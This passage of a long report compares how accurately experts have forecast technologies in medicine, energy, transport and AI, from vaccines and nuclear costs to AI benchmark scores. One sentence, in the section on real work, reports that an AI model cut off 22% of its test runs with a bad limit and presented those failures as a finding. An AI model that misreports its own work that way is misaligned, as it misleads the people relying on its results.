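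The biology was also favourable. Most people recover from COVID-19, which showed that the immune system could defeat the virus. Researchers already knew from work on related coronaviruses which of the virus's proteins to target. Moderna finalised its vaccine design within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020. Nearly all of the next eleven months were spent on testing and manufacturing.

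Even so, predicting that a particular company's vaccine would succeed would have been risky. Merck abandoned both of its COVID-19 vaccines in January 2021 after they produced weak immune responses, and CureVac's was only 48% effective in its main trial. Predicting that at least one vaccine would succeed was safer because there were dozens of candidates.

In May 2020 the US government's vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, set the most ambitious official target, which was to have 300 million doses by January 2021. Regulators authorised the first vaccine in time, but the government had distributed only about 50 million doses by the end of that month.

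The pandemic may also have sped up the development of other vaccines, though the evidence is thin. *Data-Driven Vaccine Clinical Trial Design Features and Associated Progress Patterns* (2026) covers 1,618 vaccine trials from 2012 to 2022, of which 36% led to the next stage of development. That share fell until 2017, then rose to its highest level in 2021.

### Have drugs designed with AI met expectations?

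Drugs designed with AI have met expectations in early trials, but little evidence so far suggests that they are more likely to work. In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues estimated that 80 to 90% of molecules discovered with AI had passed Phase I. They suggested that the share of such drugs reaching approval might nearly double if this continued.

Newer figures are a little less encouraging. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies passed Phase I in the latest three-year period, substantially more than other programmes at similar companies. In Phase II they did about as well as the others, and too few had finished Phase III to compare. If the later stages kept the average rates that Chancellor found, raising Phase I success to 75% would increase the overall approval rate from 6.7% to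 10.6%, a large improvement but not a doubling. This estimate is rough because it combines data from two companies and relies on a small group of AI-enabled programmes.

A high pass rate in Phase I is also hard to interpret. Chancellor shows that more than 75% of all drugs passed Phase I in 2006–2008, compared with fewer than 40% in 2021–2023. Companies now look for early signs that a drug works and drop weak candidates sooner, so a company can raise its Phase I rate by being less strict. Roland argues that this did not happen with the AI-enabled drugs, because they would then have failed more often in Phase II, and they didn't.

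Individual AI-designed drugs have had mixed results. Exscientia's DSP-1181, which its makers presented in 2020 as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, went no further than Phase I. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for a lung disease and to design rentosertib, a drug that acts on that target. In a 2025 report on 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained some lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost some. Larger trials will have to confirm this result.

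Forecasts of when AI would speed up the whole process of drug development look too optimistic so far. Most of the programmes Roland describes used AI to design a molecule, usually against a target biologists already knew. That can shorten the work before the first trial, but patients still have to enrol, take the drug and wait for its effects. According to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), trials became longer in 2025 and the gaps between them grew by three months.

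## How much do regulation, physical limits and clear measures explain?

Each of these explanations holds in only some fields. Physical limits and complicated designs probably explain much of why machines that move people or generate power improve more slowly than computers. Regulation reduces the accuracy of forecasts most when the rules change after a project has started. Clear measures seem to help the people who grade forecasts more than the people who make them.

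### The reasons Japanese panels gave

When the Japanese panels judged a topic unrealised, they could choose from five reasons: technical problems, social problems, cost, a rival technology or low demand. Yokoo reports that they cited technical problems for more than 75% of the failed medical topics across the five surveys. In energy, transport and construction, they often blamed cost as well. In communications, they blamed a rival technology for about 30% of failures in the fourth and fifth surveys, according to the Japanese original of Yokoo's article.

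A rival technology often does the job that forecasters expected of another. In 1992 experts expected an international ISDN network, which carries digital calls and data over telephone lines, to reach almost every country by 2004. The panel graded this as unrealised because of a rival technology, presumably the internet. But a 1982 topic that described an international data network without naming ISDN counted as at least partly realised. Communications forecasters could therefore predict how people would use a technology even when they were wrong about the equipment. Patients may have no such substitute when a cancer treatment fails for technical reasons.

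The panels chose these reasons afterwards, and "technical problems" applies to almost anything that doesn't yet exist. A solar cell that works but costs too much could fall under technical problems or cost. Regulation had no category, so a panel that blamed the rules probably had to choose "social problems", which also covered public opposition. The panels gave "social problems" as the reason for the failure to dispose of high-level nuclear waste by 2009.

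The reasons for failure also don't show how often a field's forecasts failed. Only 17% of the second survey's health topics had failed completely, so if three quarters of those failures were technical, technical problems stopped about one health topic in eight. Biology could therefore be the main obstacle in medicine even if medicine's forecasts weren't the least accurate.

### Do clear measures help forecasters or graders?

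Computing has measures that nearly everyone accepts, such as the number of transistors on a chip. Forecasters can extrapolate trends in these measures, engineers can use them to set targets, and judges can use them to check whether a forecast came true. Predictions about technologies with clear measures may therefore be more accurate, or they may only be easier to grade.

Nuclear power is a problem for the first view, because its construction cost per kilowatt is as clear a measure as any in computing. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) analysed the costs of 107 American plants in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*. They estimated a learning rate of −115%, meaning costs more than doubled each time total American capacity doubled, but published projections generally assume costs will fall by 1 to 10% per doubling.

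Eash-Gates and colleagues checked whether individual nuclear plant designs got cheaper with practice, which an average could hide. Costs rose in all four standard designs with more than 8 gigawatts of total capacity, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Forecasters had a clear measure and decades of data, but they still expected costs to start falling.

Two Japanese topics about amorphous silicon solar cells also had precise targets, but a clear measure wasn't enough for the experts to judge which target could be met. The 1982 topic was the practical use of cells that convert more than 8% of sunlight into electricity, and the panel graded it as realised. It did not give that grade to the 1987 topic, which had a target of 20%.

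Clear measures make more difference to grading. One 1992 topic was that by 2003 more than 70% of cancer patients would survive for five years, up from 50%. The panel graded it as unrealised. If the topic had been only that survival would improve greatly, the panel might well have graded it as partly realised.

Clear measures may explain part of information's lead over health in Japan, where panels gave full marks to information topics much more readily than to health ones. The low scores of transport and energy are much harder to explain this way, because speed and power are also easy to measure.

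According to Yokoo, long-term goals in health and life science are clear and seldom change. But a goal is less useful to a forecaster than a measure of progress, because people can agree that a drug should stop cancer from spreading without knowing how close anyone is to making one.

### Regulatory delays that forecasters can and can't plan for

Regulation usually delays a product's release, but a forecaster who knows the rules can allow for that. A forecast of when a new drug will go on sale can include the years that trials normally take. Before starting work, nuclear builders can likewise price the safety features that the rules already require. Heikkilä (2025), in *Effects of Regulatory Differences on Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs and Schedules*, used a cost model to compare two South Korean reactor designs. The one adapted for Europe has a second containment structure and a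 core catcher, which holds molten fuel after an accident. These additions explain a significant part of its higher cost per unit of power.

Changes during construction are much harder to predict. A court ruling about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland considerably delayed every American reactor then on order or under construction, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, led to new safety requirements for plants already half built. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, reports that plants under construction at the time and finished later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. These costs exclude interest, so the increase reflects rework and redesign, although costs were already rising before the accident.

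Eash-Gates and colleagues studied why the containment building, the airtight structure around a nuclear reactor, became more expensive between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety requirements that directly interfered with construction work. The full effect of regulation may be larger, because engineers also made some of the design changes for safety. But the building's direct cost was only 3 to 4% of a plant's cost, so the 30% figure may not apply to the rest of the plant.

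Poor management also made construction slower. In interviews, construction workers said they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of management problems such as missing tools and crews getting in each other's way. On recent American projects, workers installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the rate assumed in the industry's guidelines.

A second estimate of regulation's share is a little lower. In *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026) modelled the difference between a well-run American plant and a typical one, both entering service in 1987. The typical plant cost about $1.3 billion more, including interest, and took 26 months longer to build. They attributed 22% of the extra cost and 13% of the extra time to the regulator, and 41% of the cost and 28% of the time to the design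 and management team.

These percentages depend heavily on assumptions about each contractor's competence. The comparison also leaves out anything regulation added to both plants, so it measures the regulator's part in what went wrong more than the full cost of regulation.

Comparisons between countries also suggest that regulation is only part of the cause. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* covers 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose fastest in the United States and fell continuously in South Korea, where a single company designs, builds and runs the plants. The institute concludes that nuclear power has no built-in tendency to become more expensive. Other researchers dispute this because of how the institute chose and analysed its data. McMahon reports in *3 reasons nuclear power plants are more expensive in the West* that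 MIT researchers attribute the higher cost of Western reactors much more to design and construction management than to regulation.

Local politics may also matter. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022) contrasts lengthening construction times in Western countries with shorter, steadier ones in East Asia, and partly attributes the difference to how much power regional and local governments have. East Asia has such delays too. In Japan, a prefectural governor held up the magnetic-levitation railway for years.

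Forecasters could allow for delays even when they can't predict the causes. Dunning reports in *Construction delays make new nuclear power plants costlier than ever* that delays have accounted for 18% of the cost of nuclear plants since 2010, but that planners often overlook them. Governments could also make delays less common. Pielke reports that a US executive order in May 2025 told the nuclear regulator to set clearer limits on when it can require design changes during construction. If the order works, construction schedules should become easier to predict.

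### Why computers can shrink and cars can't

Computers process information, and engineers can represent the same information with a large electrical charge or a tiny one. By the laws of physics, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, but computers have always used far more than that, which has left much room for improvement. Computer hardware now uses over 100 million times less energy per logical operation than it did when modern computing began, according to an opinion article in City Journal, a think-tank magazine.

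A car has to carry people, who don't get smaller. At a steady speed on a level road, the force that its motor must overcome is roughly

½ρ*C*ₐ*Av*² + 0.01*mg*

The first term is air resistance, where ρ is the density of air, *C*ₐ the drag coefficient, *A* the frontal area and *v* the speed. The second is tyre resistance, which is about 1% of the car's weight. For a sleek 1.5-tonne car at 110 kilometres an hour, the total is about 450 newtons, or 12 to 13 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres. An efficient electric car uses perhaps 18 kilowatt-hours over that distance at the same speed, so even a perfect motor and battery would save only about a third. A smaller or lighter car could save more, but far less than a factor of 100 million.

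Heating a house has similar limits. When it is 0°C outside and 20°C inside, a perfect heat pump could deliver about 15 units of heat for each unit of electricity. Real ones deliver three or four, so a perfect one would be only about four times better. Insulation can reduce the heat a house needs, but the rooms still have to be large enough to live in.

Known physical limits should make forecasting easier, because they rule out impossible outcomes. But forecasters sometimes ignore them and expect energy technology to improve like computer chips, a mistake that City Journal calls the "Moore's Law fallacy". Limits also slow progress, which makes dates harder to predict.

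However, a limit on efficiency doesn't limit price in the same way. Ordinary solar panels converted about 15% of sunlight into electricity in 2010 and about 20% in 2020. That improvement alone would have cut the cost per watt by a quarter, but the cost of solar systems fell by about 80%. A forecast based only on the physics of solar cells would have missed most of that fall.

In medicine, researchers usually don't know the limits in advance. Engineers can calculate the least energy a car needs, but medical researchers have to run experiments and trials to find out whether a vaccine against HIV is possible.

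### Complicated designs and large units

A technology may also improve slowly because its parts depend on each other. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a simple model of this. A designer picks one part at random and tries new versions of it and of every part it affects, *d* parts in all. The designer keeps the new versions only if their total cost is lower. After many attempts, the cost of the whole technology is proportional to

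(number of attempts)^(−1/(γ*d*))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. If γ*d* is 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost. If it is 3, each doubling cuts the cost by only about 20%. The total number of parts doesn't affect this long-run rate.

Improvements become rare when a change affects several parts, because the new versions all have to be cheap at once. Suppose each part costs a tenth of its maximum, and a new version is equally likely to cost anything from zero to that maximum. A change that affects one part then has a 1 in 10 chance of lowering the total cost, compared with about 1 in 220 for a change that affects three.

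The model may also explain why some technologies improve steadily and others in jumps. When many parts hold back progress equally, total cost falls smoothly. When one highly connected part holds back the rest, the cost may hardly change for years and then drop suddenly when someone improves that part. A forecaster can extend a smooth trend but can't easily predict when a sudden drop will come.

McNerney and colleagues suggested how to test the model but did not test it on real technologies. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the link between complexity and speed of improvement on 27 technologies that were improving by 3% to 65% a year. They couldn't directly measure how much the parts of each technology interacted, so they counted six words that engineers often use to describe problems caused by these interactions, including "prevent"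 and "undesirable", in about 100 highly cited patents for each technology. Aircraft patents had the highest count.

Technologies with fewer of these words improved faster. The correlation was 0.56, which accounts for about 31% of the variation in improvement rates and is fairly good evidence for such a rough measure. But *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* finds that improvement rates are also strongly correlated with how recent the patents are and how often others cite them, so complexity is one of several possible explanations. Both studies measure how fast technologies improve, which is only indirectly related to how accurately people forecast them.

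The size of each unit may also matter, as it seems to for solar panels and reactors. *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compares energy technologies ranging from small household devices to power stations. The table gives the share of the variation in each feature explained by unit size or unit cost.

| Feature | Pattern among smaller or cheaper units | Share of variation |
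|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Costs fall more with each doubling of capacity | 33% |
| Speed of adoption | They take less time to grow from 1% to 50% of the market | 22% |
| Number of parts | They have fewer | 77% |
| Working life | They wear out sooner | 80% |

Wilson and colleagues also examined cost overruns in 350 electricity projects. The risk of an overrun tended to rise with size for nuclear, hydroelectric and thermal plants, but to fall with size for solar and wind farms, which builders assemble from many identical units.

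Not all small technologies spread quickly. Cars are fairly small, but they spread slowly because countries also had to build roads and reorganise daily life around them. The University of Amsterdam's *Think small learn fast might be the way to go* (2020) cautions that comparisons between small and large technologies also depend on how researchers calculate learning rates and how mature each technology is.

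A more serious problem with using unit size to explain forecasting accuracy is that small products can also be hard to forecast. Solar panels are small and improved quickly, but official forecasts of their cost were very poor. Pills are even smaller, and a factory can make millions of them, but that doesn't show whether a new drug will work.

### Slow replacement

People replace phones every few years but keep cars much longer. Wilson and colleagues put typical replacement times at years for boilers and consumer products, decades for cars and industrial equipment, and centuries for buildings and roads. If owners replace equipment at an even rate and every buyer chooses the new technology, its share of equipment in use after *t* years is *t* divided by the equipment's working life. The new technology would reach half of users in two years if it were a phone that lasts four years, and in eight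 years if it were a car that lasts 16.

Slow replacement of equipment can therefore explain failed adoption forecasts in transport and energy only when forecasters overlook it. Forecasters who account for it have an advantage, because most of the equipment that will be in use in ten years already exists. This is largely why EIA's projections of American nuclear generation were so accurate.

### Where each explanation fits

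| Explanation | Computing | Energy | Transport | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady cost trends | Fits | Fails for solar, where forecasters expected the trend to slow | Fails for airliner speed, where the trend stopped | Fits DNA sequencing but not cures |
| Clear measures | Fits, except for clock speed | Fails for nuclear costs | Fails, because speed and sales are easy to measure | Fits the grading more than the forecasting |
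| Regulation | Fits, because there was little of it | Fits nuclear but not solar | Fits supersonic flight but not hydrogen cars | Fits delays, but not whether a treatment works |
| Physical limits | Fits | Fits heating but not the price of solar panels | Fits | Fits, but the limits are often unknown |
| Complicated designs | Fits chips | Fits nuclear | Fits aircraft | Untested for drugs |
| Large units | Fits, because chips are small | Fits the cost of reactors, but solar forecasts were poor too | Fits railways but not cars | Fails, because pills are small |
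| Slow replacement | Fits | Fits adoption forecasts | Fits adoption forecasts | Mostly fails, because doctors can switch drugs quickly |

Slow replacement and civilian regulation are unlikely to have caused the gap in accuracy between informational and physical technologies in Kott and Perconti's military forecasts. The assessors ignored how many systems armies had bought, and no safety agency had to license the weapons for public sale. Physical limits and complicated designs could both have contributed.

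Existing data can't easily separate those two, because they tend to occur together. Basnet and Magee describe an argument by the MIT engineer Daniel Whitney that designers can stop one part of a chip from disturbing the next because chips use so little power. Physics makes machines that handle a lot of power more complicated to design, because their parts must be closely matched to work efficiently and because they produce heat and other side effects that designers must control.

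Large software projects would be a better test, because they are complicated but don't involve moving anything heavy. In 1992 Japanese experts expected that by 2009 new methods of checking software would make large programs quick to develop and free of errors. The panel graded this forecast as unrealised and gave technical problems as the reason. This supports complexity as an explanation, but it is only one forecast.

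Researchers could test the effect of clear measures now by sorting Japan's 4,320 old topics by whether each includes a number, then comparing the grades within each field. If topics with numbers were fully realised more often, clear measures may help forecasters, but if those topics only received fewer "partly realised" grades, clear measures probably help mainly the graders.

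## Where does AI sit among these fields?

AI improves much as computing does, but adopting it can take as long as introducing a new vehicle or medicine. Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests of ability, after decades of expecting too much of it. Their forecasts of its use have been too high in some cases and too low in others.

### Early over-optimism

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

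*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Predictions that had already failed looked much like recent ones, and experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. The expected wait for fusion and for the prevention of cancer metastasis also stayed much the same for decades. The collection may exaggerate the problem, because people are more likely to publish and remember a striking prediction than a cautious one.

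Japan's national surveys show expert interest in AI falling and then recovering. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched about 10,000 survey topics for mentions of AI and found 122. There were 13 in the 1987 survey and 14 in 1992, but only one in 2005 and none in 2010. The number then rose to 29 in 2019 and 44 in the twelfth survey.

Neural networks began winning image-recognition contests in 2012, two years after the survey with no AI topics, and ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Both fell well within the survey's thirty-year range, but leaving them out can't lower its hit rate, which counts only the topics it included. Kishimoto and Tomizawa's search would have missed any topic that didn't use the term AI, such as one on machine translation, so the experts may have foreseen more than the search found.

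Experts gave low or middling importance scores to the early topics closest to today's chatbots. A workstation that could stand in for a secretary scored 61 out of 100 in 1987 and 53 in 1992. A teaching system with an experienced teacher's knowledge scored 51 and then 46, and a home adviser for parents and children scored 30. Scores were higher for a system for safe take-off and landing (89) and a robot that would work in space (90). AI that imitated human thought processes was in between, with 77 in 1987. The scores don't show when the experts expected each technology to arrive.

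### Recent forecasts of test scores

Since 2021, the errors have mostly been in the opposite direction. That August, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group started a contest to forecast AI's scores on four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. One was MATH, the group's own set of competition problems for high-school students. At the time, the best AI solved 6.9% of them.

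Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the forecasts with the scores in June 2022. Forecasters had predicted 12.7% on MATH, but the best system reached 50.3%, a level they had not expected until 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, they had predicted 57% and the result was about 68%. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected in recognising actions in videos, and somewhat slower in recognising images altered to fool the computer.

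The MATH result came out on the day the forecast was due. Had it come out a day later, the best score on the due date would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic. Checking a forecast on a single date can therefore be misleading in a field that moves in jumps. But the forecast for 2025 was also far too cautious, and the timing of one announcement can't explain that. If the 2025 forecast were scored only on whether the result arrived by the deadline, it would count as correct, even though it was off by three years on a four-year horizon.

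Forecasters did better the following year. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the best MATH score had reached 69.6% by June 2023, slightly below his median forecast. By September 2024, OpenAI's o1 model had reached about 95%.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting all kinds of events. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the test's 172 questions were known, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports on them.

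Superforecasters and experts had both given low probabilities to the progress that AI made. Superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance to the results AI achieved on the MATH benchmark and 7.2% to those on MMLU, while experts gave 21.4% and 25%. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high-school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

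The same experts and superforecasters were too optimistic about energy. Experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes among experts and 0.32 million among superforecasters, so even the superforecasters' median was 32 times the actual amount.

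This comparison between fields is unusually fair because the horizons and methods were similar and the forecasters came from the same tournament. But the AI questions were about test scores, while the energy questions were about costs and how much companies would build. That difference might explain the opposite errors as much as the fields themselves do.

Individual participants also did no better overall than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Those rules suited the many questions about rare events or slow-moving quantities, but assuming no change would have produced a very inaccurate forecast for the MATH benchmark.

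### Forecasts of use and revenue

People who follow AI closely have forecast its test scores more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of a survey that asked 421 people, around the end of 2024, about the year ahead. The respondents were unusually optimistic about progress, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

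| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench, where human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Everyday computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
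| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The survey respondents badly underestimated revenue, partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure. If they had started from a newer figure and assumed that revenue would triple in a year, which was the fastest growth that many of them assumed, they would have predicted $19.2 billion. They also expected the public to worry about AI more than it did.

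By contrast, an analysis for Open Philanthropy of another set of AI forecasts found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Some of these quantities had little to do with AI, such as the performance of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, few of which are used by companies to train AI models.

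In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute also began asking a standing panel of experts for longer-range forecasts. In results published that November, only 23% of the experts expected AI to saturate the FrontierMath test (score too high for it to measure further progress) by the end of 2030. Ten months later, a model saturated the test's hardest tier. The panel's median forecasts for 2030, which can't be scored yet, were that AI would assist with 18% of American working hours and driverless cars would provide 20% of ride-hailing trips.

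### What AI researchers expected

In successive surveys of AI researchers, expected dates have moved closer. Katja Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, the respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2061. The date for a 50% chance was about 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. In Japan's surveys, by contrast, expected dates usually moved further away.

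AI survey forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for machines being able to do every task was 2047, but the date for every occupation was 2116. The two questions are close in meaning, so the 69-year gap suggests that neither date deserves much weight.

Narrower forecasts from 2016 are easier to check. The researchers' median forecast for when AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, was about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam papers, on which the best human scored 90. The researchers also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as quickly as a shop worker by about 2022, but no robot could by then. These are only two forecasts, but they fit the wider gap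 between informational and physical technologies.

### Computing power and training loss

The closest thing AI has to Moore's law is the growth in one of its inputs, the computing power used to train the largest models. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, that computing power grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and 2024.

Researchers can also measure what that computing power achieves. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, called a token. If it gives a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Averaged over a long text, this is the training loss, and lower is better. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and several colleagues found that loss follows a steady curve:

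loss ∝ (computing power)^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used a curve of this kind to forecast GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

But the trend in loss over time has changed sharply. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, fitted a line with one bend to these losses. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster.

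A forecaster who extended the old trend in early 2026 would have greatly underestimated progress. There are at least two possible explanations for the acceleration. AI may now be speeding up AI research, in which case the new rate could last or increase. Or OpenAI may have been catching up. *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post (gw, 2026), argues that the company failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then applied the delayed improvements all at once. If so, the average over the whole period, roughly 0.05 a year, may predict future progress better than either the old or the new rate.

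The measurements are also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that partway through the series OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and that the sample of code is small. One critic suspects that the bend is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, we would know little about what the model can do. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly. Most of that progress came from later training, in which models learn by trying tasks and getting rewards for success. Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The two models had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Kaplan (2026) writes in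 *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after the first stage of training but does not capture the effect of the later stage. Forecasters of computing had the same difficulty when they knew the price of memory but could not foresee the spreadsheet.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures of AI capability around the time that models learned to reason at length before answering. The fourth showed no change in pace. nostalgebraist (2026) argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, so each company may have had one jump from the same new training method.

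METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. It used to double about every seven months, but more recently it has doubled about every three and a half, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. Over two years the slower rate multiplies the time horizon by 11 and the faster one by 116, so a forecast that misses one change in the growth rate can be wrong by a factor of ten.

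A fast trend still makes dates easier to forecast, as it does for transistors. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. Even at the slowest of those rates, if an AI service has to become ten times cheaper than a forecaster assumed before people will use it, the forecast will be only about a year too early.

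### Benchmarks that fill up

Benchmarks give AI clearer measures than most fields have, but only for a short time. In July 2025 the best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4, its hardest set of problems, was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% and solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier AI (QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026). Epoch AI, which runs the test, then declared the tier saturated.

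AI test scores can't rise above 100%, whereas a trend in chip costs can continue for decades. Forecasters who want to look further ahead need a harder test, and its early scores may be a poor guide to how long it will stay hard. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. With $300 of computing per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and four other models solved none. Early scores on the MATH benchmark were also very low, but models solved half of it within a year.

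Benchmark forecasts also become less useful as companies train models for the tests. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study of software fixes that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. All the fixes had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them. A forecaster could predict the benchmark score exactly and still overestimate how much programming AI would take over.

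### Doing a real job

Epoch AI has tried to measure that difference by giving models some of its own staff's work, such as analysing data, designing charts and planning research. In October 2026 the two leading models met 65% of the criteria Epoch uses to judge its employees, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*. None of the models' work was good enough to accept without changes. In one experiment GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of its test runs gave no answer, and it presented the failures as a discovery about the models being tested.

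Newer models did no better on the strictest measure. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that in November, none of the six models it tested met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but Fable scored 17 points higher on the real work. A forecast of the index would not have shown that difference.

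Despite these results, AI could still take over tasks at work quickly. A model that scores 65% may save an employee little time, because someone still has to find and fix its mistakes, but people can hand over a task quickly once a model meets the required standard. This has already happened with simple charts. Epoch removed that task from the test because a model could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates it. A forecaster who measures progress by how much work people have handed over may therefore see very little change for a while and then a lot at once.

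Cost can also stop people from using a model that works. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that the best model already costs more than it is worth for many tasks. They expect AI's effects to become even more uneven across the economy.

### Permission to prescribe

In medicine, the law can set the pace even when a model is ready. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes how supervision loosens in stages:

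| Patients | What a doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a sample each week |

The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, and a more capable model would still need new permission to prescribe anything else. It also would not get through these stages any faster unless it attracted more patients.

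The pilot also shows how much the wording of a forecast matters. "An AI will prescribe a new medicine by the end of 2026" has come true only on a generous reading, because a doctor still approves each prescription. "AI will write a tenth of American prescriptions" would depend on other states, insurers, doctors and the courts, so nobody could predict its date from a benchmark score.

### The case for treating AI like computing

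People who expect AI to follow computing's pattern can point to the steady growth in computing power and to recent forecasts that have been too cautious. Researchers can also test a new training method in days or weeks, while a drug developer may wait ten years to learn whether a treatment works. Because AI spreads as software, a company can give all its customers a better model overnight, whereas most drivers keep their cars for many years.

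AI may also speed up its own development, which no vehicle or drug can do. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that AI is already much better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realised. He thinks its labour has roughly doubled the speed of progress, and that a shortage of computing power has not prevented this. AI companies can use AI in their own research without waiting for hospitals or regulators to change.

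The counterargument is that running more experiments takes more computers, which companies can't copy the way they copy software. Davidson considers this limit plausible at a later stage and thinks a runaway acceleration is far from inevitable. Long trends in computing can also stop, as the growth in clock speed did, and AI's trends are much younger.

### The case for the pace of institutions

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for slower change. It distinguishes improvements in AI methods from the products companies build with them, and from the spread of those products through the economy. The spread is slowest because people have to learn new skills and organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around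 it, which took decades.

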